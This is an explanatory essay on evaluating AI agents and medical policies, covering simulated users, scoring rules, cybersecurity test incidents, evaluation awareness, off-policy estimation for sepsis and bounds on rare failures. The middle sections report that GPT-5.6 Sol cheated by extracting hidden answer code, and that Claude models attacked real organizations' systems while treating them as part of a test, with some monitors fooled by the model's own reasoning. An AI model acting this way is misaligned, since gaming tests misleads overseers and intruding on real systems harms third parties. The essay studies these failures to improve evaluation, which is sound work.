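In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 as the agent on all 165 tau-bench retail and airline tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States, in three batches, to play the customers, so that each task had three human conversations. They also had 31 language models play the same customers.

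The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages and a polite expression in 15.3%, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% for GPT-4o simulating the customer. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave their details in fragments and took eight turns, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three.

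To score each simulator's realism, Zhou and colleagues compared the rate of each behaviour in the simulator, M, with the rate in people, H:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6. The overall index averages four groups of such scores with two other scores, one for how well the simulator reproduces the agent's success rates and one for how well it reproduces people's ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, and the batches of people, compared with each other, scored 92.7.

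A simulator with a low index can still give a fairly accurate success rate. GPT-4o's index was only 71.2, but its calibration error was 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points between batches of people. The researchers based difficulty levels on the average over all the simulators, so chance results from any one simulator had little effect on the levels. Making a simulator more lifelike in one respect can make the success rate less accurate. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

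People often disagreed with the scoring software too. They judged 70.6% of the recorded failures to be successes, and 33% of the recorded successes to be failures or only partial successes. Some of the disagreement comes from rigid scoring and known faults in the tasks. But a customer also cannot see the database, and may be satisfied with an agent that has refunded the wrong item.

Simulated users can match people in aggregate but still predict individuals poorly. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus and built a simulated twin of each person from their background and preferences. The twins took a similar number of turns and mostly agreed with the people on whether to buy, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product.

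Zhou and colleagues consider simulators valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models, but say that claims about real users need separate tests with people. Their results support the second point well. The first is plausible, but neither tau-bench study could test it, because each paired people with only one agent. Simulation will rank agents correctly if the simulated customers' patience helps every agent equally, but it will hide the advantage of an agent that is unusually good with curt or confused customers.

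### How cheating changes a score

An agent can sometimes score well without doing the task, although evaluators usually assume it can't. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the agent completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

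METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same agent software, and the estimate depended heavily on how it counted those runs:

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
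|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in 50 of 100 runs, fails honestly in 20 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 71% (50 out of 70) if the evaluator discards those runs. Without cheating, the agent would have succeeded in between 50 and 80 of the runs. An evaluator who discards the 30 runs is assuming that the agent would have done as well in them as in the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve.

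Time horizons exaggerate these differences. METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so the two higher estimates lie far beyond the longest task. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. It considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

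How success should be defined depends on what the score is for. A programmer who needs working software should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes its tests by copying the answers does not do the job. METR normally counts it as failure too. Someone who wants to know the most a model might be able to do cannot treat a cheating run as proof that the model is unable to do the task. Even a score that counts detected cheating as failure is too high if some cheating went undetected. That score also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of tasks, which METR believes influence how often models cheat.

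### Tests that reached real organizations

In cybersecurity tests, a model tries to break into a fictional target, so the test must be isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during such tests. Anthropic had assumed that the test machines had no internet access and told the models so in their instructions, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

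Anthropic found the incidents in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 past runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing in the company's account suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The review missed a case from January, which Anthropic reported in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

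In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its later account differs by model:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real.
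- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model investigated whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it realized the mistake.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, involved in the January case, treated the systems as part of the exercise without calling them simulated.

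Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models as well as the faulty setup, in which the evaluators told the models their own mistaken belief about the environment. But correct information about internet access may not be enough to prevent unauthorized actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorized actions.

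### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, its score may not describe its behaviour in use.

The simplest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to count how often it mentions a test or simulation in its written reasoning. Models do not write down everything that influences them, though. Evaluators can also ask the model directly, but the answers may depend on how they ask. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about an incident involving it, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

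A stronger method is to restart a run from a chosen point, change the evidence about whether the setting is real, and see whether the model acts differently. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped. Anthropic also showed pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of the model without the history of the run, and these copies were much more likely to interpret the evidence as coming from a real system. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity, but in this case the results were only weakly informative.

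Another approach measures how realistic the test is. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a "realism win rate", which measures how easily one can tell records of automated tests from records of real use.

When Anthropic tried to reproduce the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so the experiment can't measure how often they would do the same in a real setting.

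Knowing that a model can recognize tests is not enough to tell whether its test results overstate or understate how often it acts harmfully in real use. Suppose a model recognizes 75% of test runs as tests and mistakes 5% of real uses for tests. If it acts harmfully in 40% of the runs it takes for tests and 2% of the others, its rate of harmful action will be 30.5% in testing and 3.9% in real use. If it instead behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, acting harmfully in 1% of those runs and 10% of the others, the rate will be about 3% in testing and almost 10% in real use.

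This calculation assumes that the belief causes the behaviour. But a model may choose an action first and then conclude that the setting is a test because that justifies the action, as Mythos 5 may have done. It might then justify the action the same way in real use, and the high test score would be closer to the truth.

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and recognizing a test may not change how it behaves. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning substantially about the test environment, but was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

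### Checks on the users, the scoring and the separation

The evaluator can repeat the test with several models simulating the user and have people replace the simulated user in a random sample of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend including easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether agents rank the same with people as with simulated users, which requires people to test more than one agent. The evaluator can also use the results from people to correct the simulated score, as with paired trials for robots. The people should resemble the expected users, because a correction based on speakers of Standard American English might be badly wrong for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

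Before scoring an agent, the evaluator should confirm that every task has a permitted solution and that the software accepts it. Anthropic notes that agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible, which makes them more likely to leave the intended scope. Someone can also try to pass the test without doing the tasks, to find loopholes before the agent does. The evaluator should decide how to count cheating before seeing the results, and also report the scores that other ways of counting it would give.

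Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the test machines are isolated. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the machines are misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. A live monitor should end any run that goes outside the permitted scope.

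Evaluators can also search old records. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. But a scan can miss cases, as Anthropic's first one did, and a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning can repeat its mistakes. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of the incidents, those that read the reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A direct check of network connections does not depend on the model's account of whether its environment is simulated.

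## Estimating real performance from past records

A hospital cannot let an untested program set drug doses just to test it, and no simulator reproduces severely ill patients reliably enough to replace that test. But the hospital has records of what its doctors did and what happened to the patients. Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate the value of another. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the method as critical wherever running the new policy would be expensive, risky or unethical.

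Simply comparing the patients who received a treatment with those who did not can give the wrong answer. Suppose a hospital's records cover 1,000 patients:

| Cases | Patients | Received the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 100 | 95% | 90% |
| Severe | 500 | 400 | 70% | 50% |

The drug helps both groups. If every patient received it, 82.5% would survive, and if nobody did, 70% would. But only 75% of the patients who received it survived, compared with 82% of the others, because the doctors gave it mostly to severe cases.

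### Importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to records that the new policy would produce more often than the doctors did. Let π_b be the doctors' policy, π_e the policy under evaluation, and R the total reward in a record. The weight of a record with T decisions is:

w = [π_e(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_T | s_T) / π_b(a_T | s_T)]

With N records, the estimated value is:

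V̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢRᵢ

To evaluate the policy of always giving the drug, we weight each treated mild case by 1/0.2, or 5, and each treated severe case by 1/0.8, or 1.25. Untreated patients get a weight of zero. The estimate is (5 × 95 + 1.25 × 280) / 1,000, or 82.5%, which is correct.

This method needs no model of how patients respond to treatment, but it does need the correct probability of each decision the doctors made. A website that picks advertisements at random can log these probabilities exactly, whereas a hospital has to estimate them. The recorded state must also include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and the doctors must have sometimes chosen each treatment that the new policy would choose.

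*From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (2019) gives a step-wise version, which weights each reward only by the decisions up to that point. This reduces noise if rewards arrive throughout a record, but helps little if the only reward is survival at the end.

### Effective sample size

The weights become a problem when a record contains many decisions. Suppose a new policy always recommends one action, and the doctors take that action with probability 0.5 at each of ten steps. The chance that a record matches throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024. Out of 10,000 patients, about ten have usable records, each with a weight of 1,024. The number depends heavily on how closely the two policies agree:

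| Chance of a match at each step | Usable records, 5 steps | Usable records, 10 steps | Usable records, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 313 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 3,277 | 1,074 | 115 |
| 0.95 | 7,738 | 5,987 | 3,585 |

If 12 of the 10,000 records happen to match and ten of those patients survived, importance sampling estimates the survival rate at 10 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 102.4%. Weighted importance sampling avoids such impossible results by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records:

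V̂ = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This gives 10/12, or 83.3%. The weighted estimate is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the data grow. It needs the same correct probabilities as the unweighted one.

Neither figure shows that it comes from a dozen patients. The effective sample size does:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the non-zero weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of matching records. With ten matching records and a survival rate of 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for 10,000 patients.

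Some evaluators count the records with non-zero weights instead, but a small change to the policy can inflate this count. Suppose there are two possible actions at each step and the new policy takes its preferred one 99% of the time rather than always. All 10,000 records now have non-zero weights, but most of the weights are tiny, and the effective sample size is only about 12.

### The doubly robust estimator

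An evaluator can also fit a model that predicts the outcome of each action, and average its predictions for the new policy. This uses every record, but the estimate inherits the model's errors. The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them. For a single decision, it is:

V̂ = (1/N) Σ [ r̂(sᵢ, π_e) + (π_e(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_b(aᵢ | sᵢ)) × (Rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

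Here r̂(s, a) is the predicted reward of action a, and r̂(s, π_e) is the average predicted reward of the actions the new policy would take. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) explains that the estimate is unbiased if either the reward model or the action probabilities are accurate.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts 85% survival for everyone who takes the drug. If the evaluator uses the right treatment probabilities, the correction is [5 × (95 − 85) + 1.25 × (280 − 340)] / 1,000, or −2.5 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 82.5%. If the model is right but the evaluator wrongly assumes that doctors treated everyone with probability 0.5, the prediction errors cancel within each group, and the estimate is again 82.5%. If the model and the probabilities are both wrong in these ways, the estimate is 75%, the same as the misleading raw figure.

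For a sequence of decisions, the evaluator works backwards from the last step:

V̂ₜ = V̂(sₜ) + (π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)) × [rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Q̂(s, a) is the modelled value of taking action a in state s and then following the new policy, and V̂(s) is its average over the new policy's actions. Either this model or the doctors' probabilities must be right at every step. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the method guided importance sampling, because the model guides the weighted estimate without replacing it. When very few records match, though, little data is available to correct the model.

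### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical test of these methods concerns sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents a program that recommends doses of both.

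"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care" describes a treatment policy developed on 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour steps and used a clustering algorithm to group the steps into 750 states, based on 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results. Five dose levels each for intravenous fluids and vasopressors gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. A planner then found the best policy in the resulting Markov decision process (MDP), which excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

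The researchers built 500 such models and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on its value, estimated by weighted importance sampling. Choosing the best of 500 can inflate its score, so they tested the policy on a separate database of 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units, using death in hospital as the outcome. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

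The claimed improvement is very large. On this reward scale, a value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, while 16.4% of the patients in the test database died in hospital. The researchers noted that over the previous 10 to 15 years, attempts to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed. They called for clinical trials before any use of the program.

### Few matching records

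*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had described the problems with such estimates five months earlier. Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal co-wrote both papers. The earlier one evaluates a similar policy, also with 750 states and 25 actions, on MIMIC-III data.

Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, an average of only 25 had non-zero weights. Their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients. The same problem appears with other drugs. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* reports effective sample sizes of 3 out of 2,531 patients and 8 out of 274, which it describes as too small to evaluate its policy with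 reasonable certainty.

In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, the policy of never giving either treatment scored best. The only patients whose care matches that policy throughout are those who received neither treatment, and they were already less ill. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out a similar result in the AI Clinician paper, where giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that the program isn't graded on hard cases because it acts differently from the doctors in those cases.

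Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the zero-drug score does come from the healthiest patients, but the program's score does not. If it did, they argued, the program would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. This is a fair answer to the charge that the program learned to avoid treatment. It is less convincing as a defense of the score, because the program still recommends no vasopressors 70% of the time, and the records that match its recommendations throughout a stay may well come disproportionately from patients who needed little treatment.

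The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors chose the recommended action more than 5% of the time, which is some evidence that the advice is not bizarre. But if doctors match the program 5% of the time, only one record in 400 will match for two steps in a row.

As further evidence, the researchers simulated the doctors' policy in their model, which predicted a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the actual 22.5%. But this check only tests the model on the policy that produced the data, and the mail-order study showed that a model can be accurate for that policy and still overestimate how well a new one would perform.

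The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, and found the same U-shaped curve for their learned policy, a random policy and a policy of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap even when the recommendation is useless. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that their own plot averages the gap over a patient's stay, so a litre too much followed by a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

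### Sensitivity to how the states are defined

The clustering algorithm starts from random positions, so running it again produces slightly different states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same data into 100 states five times and learned a policy each time. On average, the four later policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. A large effective sample would not solve this problem, because each policy would still depend on an arbitrary choice of states.

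The length of the time steps matters too. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses, then recovers after a vasopressor, within a single four-hour step. The average for that step may look normal, so the program could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours is coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

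Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the AI Clinician with one-hour steps. In one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on only 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and that one patient proves little. Both objections seem right, so the example shows how the method can fail but not what the AI Clinician would have recommended.

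### How unrecorded causes turn an estimate into a range

A doctor may choose a treatment because of something the database doesn't record, such as how a patient looks. If that factor also affects survival, it is a hidden confounder. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can show that the data include every confounder, so evaluators need clinicians to judge what is missing.

Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude decisions to stop treating dying patients from the AI Clinician's data by removing patients who died soon after doctors stopped their vasopressors. But this rule removes only patients who died, which could make stopping the drugs look safer than it was. *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026) raises the problem again, warning that earlier decisions shape the outcomes in retrospective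 data.

An evaluator can at least calculate how much a hidden cause could change the result. A common method is to assume that the hidden cause multiplies or divides the odds of treatment by at most Γ. If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding.

Suppose the hospital in the first example did not record which cases were severe. Half of all patients received the drug, so the apparent odds of treatment are 1 and every treated patient has a weight of 2. If the real odds lie between 1/Γ and Γ, the weight can be anything from 1 + 1/Γ to 1 + Γ. To find the lowest possible survival rate with the drug, we give the 125 treated patients who died the largest weights possible, while keeping the total weight at 1,000. With Γ = 2, each death has a weight of 3, so deaths make up 375 of the 1,000 and the survival rate is 62.5%. Giving the deaths the smallest weights possible produces the highest possible survival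 rate.

| Γ | Survival if everyone gets the drug | Survival if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 82% |
| 1.25 | 71.9–77.5% | 79.8–83.8% |
| 2 | 62.5–81.3% | 73.0–86.5% |
| 4 | 46.9–84.4% | 55.0–88.8% |

Once Γ exceeds about 1.39, the ranges overlap, so the drug might be better after all. The true rates, 82.5% and 70%, lie outside the ranges for Γ = 2 but inside those for Γ = 4. The right value is 4 because the odds of treatment were 4 for severe cases and 1/4 for mild ones, but the evaluator cannot learn this from the records. The evaluator can get some guidance by hiding a recorded variable, such as blood pressure, and seeing how much the estimated odds of treatment change, though an unrecorded cause might matter more.

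Ranges widen quickly as the number of decisions grows. In this example, the largest possible weight is Γ times the smallest. Over ten such decisions, it would be Γ¹⁰ times the smallest, or about nine times even with Γ = 1.25.

### Whether the estimates rank policies correctly

Choosing between policies requires only ranking them correctly, not estimating their values accurately, but small effective samples make the ranking unreliable too. Suppose the true survival rates under two policies are 80% and 70%. If each estimate comes from 25 equally weighted records, the better policy will have the higher estimate about 79% of the time. With 167 records each, this rises to about 98%.

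Different estimators can also rank the same policies differently. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiments, the learned policy appeared best under a weighted doubly robust estimator, while giving no treatment appeared best under a version without the outcome model. The outcome model alone valued the learned policy at about 70, although a value of 50 corresponded to no deaths at the average length of stay. Some of this overestimate carried over to the doubly robust estimate, so its more plausible ranking is not necessarily more trustworthy.

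Recent comparisons of sepsis programs still rely on such estimates. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) uses a model of future rewards fitted to MIMIC-III to estimate values of 0.487 for the AI Clinician and 0.529 for a later program. *ClinSDT* (2026) reports the best overall result for its own program, but scores each program with a different learned forecaster. The paper acknowledges that the values therefore have no shared independent scale. A program's higher score may reflect a more optimistic forecaster rather than better decisions.

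Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) provide a rare comparison with expert judgement in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They first used weighted importance sampling to evaluate a different sepsis program on 6,928 patients. Its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower than the doctors'. That deficit could be due to chance, but the policy's score relative to the doctors' was significantly lower for these patients than for the others.

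Five sepsis experts then rated every possible treatment in six complex cases, and 228 doctors chose treatments for some or all of them. Always following the program's single recommendation would have given an optimal choice in 31.8% of decisions. Doctors without advice made an optimal choice 47.1% of the time, and doctors who saw the recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, though the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. The experts' ratings agree with the estimate for complex patients but not with the overall estimate. Six cases are too few to validate the method, and the ratings don't measure patient outcomes. The experiment also shows that always following a program can give very different results from showing its advice to doctors, who often changed poor recommendations into better ones.

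### Actions that nobody took

If doctors never took an action in a given state, its probability under π_b is zero and there are no records of it to weight. The weighted estimate then describes only the patients for whom the new policy chooses treatments that doctors have tried in the same state. For the other patients, a doubly robust estimate relies entirely on its outcome model. Without such a model, the survival rate for an untried treatment could be anything from 0 to 100%.

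Planners may favour rarely tried actions because there is no evidence against them. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treated these patients aggressively and many died anyway, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment higher, though it had hardly been tried. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarizes a similar concern that the estimated values of rare actions may be high but noisy. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating only policies close to what doctors already do. This makes the estimates more reliable but rules out any treatment that doctors have not tried.

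Running a program silently alongside doctors does not remove this limit, because when the two disagree, the patient's outcome still follows from the doctor's choice. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is the protocol for an observational study in four intensive care units to check whether the software works reliably in real time. A second observational study, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), planned to enrol 64 participants, and a registry copy from June 2026 lists its status as unknown. A silent test can show how often doctors and the program agree, and whether the program receives its data on time.

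A randomized trial could fill this gap for treatments that doctors consider acceptable but have rarely used. Because the researchers would set the probability of each treatment, they would know π_b exactly, and no unrecorded cause could influence who received which treatment.

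## Bounding the rate of rare failures when test conditions differ from use

Even a well-run test provides little information about failures too rare to occur during it. A delivery robot that completes 1,000 trials without injuring anyone may still injure people on rare occasions, but the evaluator can calculate an upper limit on how often this happens.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because a system with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time:

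(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the 2013 rate.

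The rule assumes that failures are independent, but they often come in clusters. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, in which a test car left autonomous mode, from four companies in California. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements were independent, and Pony AI's varied about three times as much. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, but the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for the extra variation.

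### When the weather in the test differs from the weather in use

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Reliability engineers use the term "operating profile" for the share of a system's use that falls under each condition. Suppose the delivery robot fails on 0.1% of trips in clear weather and 5% of trips in rain. If 5% of the test trips are in rain, the failure rate in the test is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or 0.345%. If 30% of real trips are in rain, the rate in use is 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 5%, or 1.57%, about 4.6 times as high, even though the robot's failure rate in each kind of weather is the same.

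An evaluator who recorded the weather on each trip can correct for this by reweighting, which means estimating the failure rate λᵢ in each condition and combining these rates according to the shares uᵢ expected in use:

failure rate in use = Σ uᵢλᵢ

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If 500 of 10,000 test trips were in rain, the reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.29 percentage points, because it depends mostly on those 500 trips. If 3,000 were in rain, it would be 0.12 points. Reweighting also treats all rain alike, so if the test trips took place in drizzle and the real ones in downpours, the estimated failure rate will still be too low.

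With no failures at all, the evaluator has no measured failure rates to reweight. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) derived conservative bounds for differing test and operating profiles in *Deriving a Frequentist Conservative Confidence Bound for Probability of Failure per Demand*. They were concerned with systems that respond to separate demands, such as a protection system that has to shut down a plant when something goes wrong. The basic argument is short. If tᵢ is the share of tests in condition i, then:

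Σ uᵢλᵢ = Σ (uᵢ/tᵢ) × tᵢλᵢ ≤ (largest uᵢ/tᵢ) × Σ tᵢλᵢ

The last sum is the failure rate in the test, which the rule of three bounds at 3/n. The failure rate in use is therefore at most 3/n times the largest ratio between a condition's share in use and its share in the test. For rain, this ratio is 30/5, or 6, so 1,000 trials without a failure give a bound of 1.8% instead of 0.3%. The bound is conservative because it allows for the robot failing only in rain.

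A team can use the same formula to plan a test when it doesn't know the operating profile exactly. If rain will make up between 20% and 40% of real trips, the team should run a third of its tests in rain. Neither rain nor dry weather can then be more than 1.2 times as common in use as in the test, and the bound after 1,000 trials is 0.36%. But if the robot will also operate in snow and the team never tested it there, the ratio is infinite and this method gives no bound.

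### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculation that gives 275 million miles leaves out what engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. Bayesian methods can include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, but nobody can justify every detail of such a distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore require the assessor to state only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal ε. Among all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence in the system.

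When there have been no failures in n miles, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, and the rest just above the highest acceptable rate, p. The unsafe systems are then as hard as possible to distinguish from safe ones. The resulting confidence that the rate is at most p is:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose p is the human fatality rate and the goal ε is a tenth of it. The number of fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence then depends heavily on θ:

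| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal (θ) | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

With θ at 90%, the fleet needs less than a third of Kalra and Paddock's distance. With θ at 50%, it needs slightly more. (The two kinds of confidence do not mean the same thing, since the rule of three assigns no probability to the failure rate itself.)

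The assessor has to justify θ with evidence from before the road test, such as design reviews, proofs about the software or simulations. If the simulations share the car's mistakes, θ will be too high and the road test will not quickly correct it. An assessor who chose 90% but should have chosen 50% would claim 95% confidence after 76 million miles, when the correct θ supports only 68%. Once a failure has occurred, the method also needs a lower limit on the failure rate. Without one, the worst prior would assign all the good systems a failure rate of zero. A failure is impossible at that rate, so a single one would reduce the confidence to zero. The method still assumes that the conditions in the test match those in use.

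### Finding rare failures in simulation

Testers can make failures happen sooner by making the test harder. Pan and colleagues list three ways to do this: run more task cycles, feed the system faulty or hostile inputs, or run it in harsher surroundings. The second and third usually raise the failure rate, so testers have to convert the result to a rate for normal conditions.

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between simulation and real use by weighting each failure, with the same kind of weights as for medical records. If an event sequence x has probability f(x) in real use and g(x) in the simulation, a failure in that sequence gets weight f(x)/g(x).

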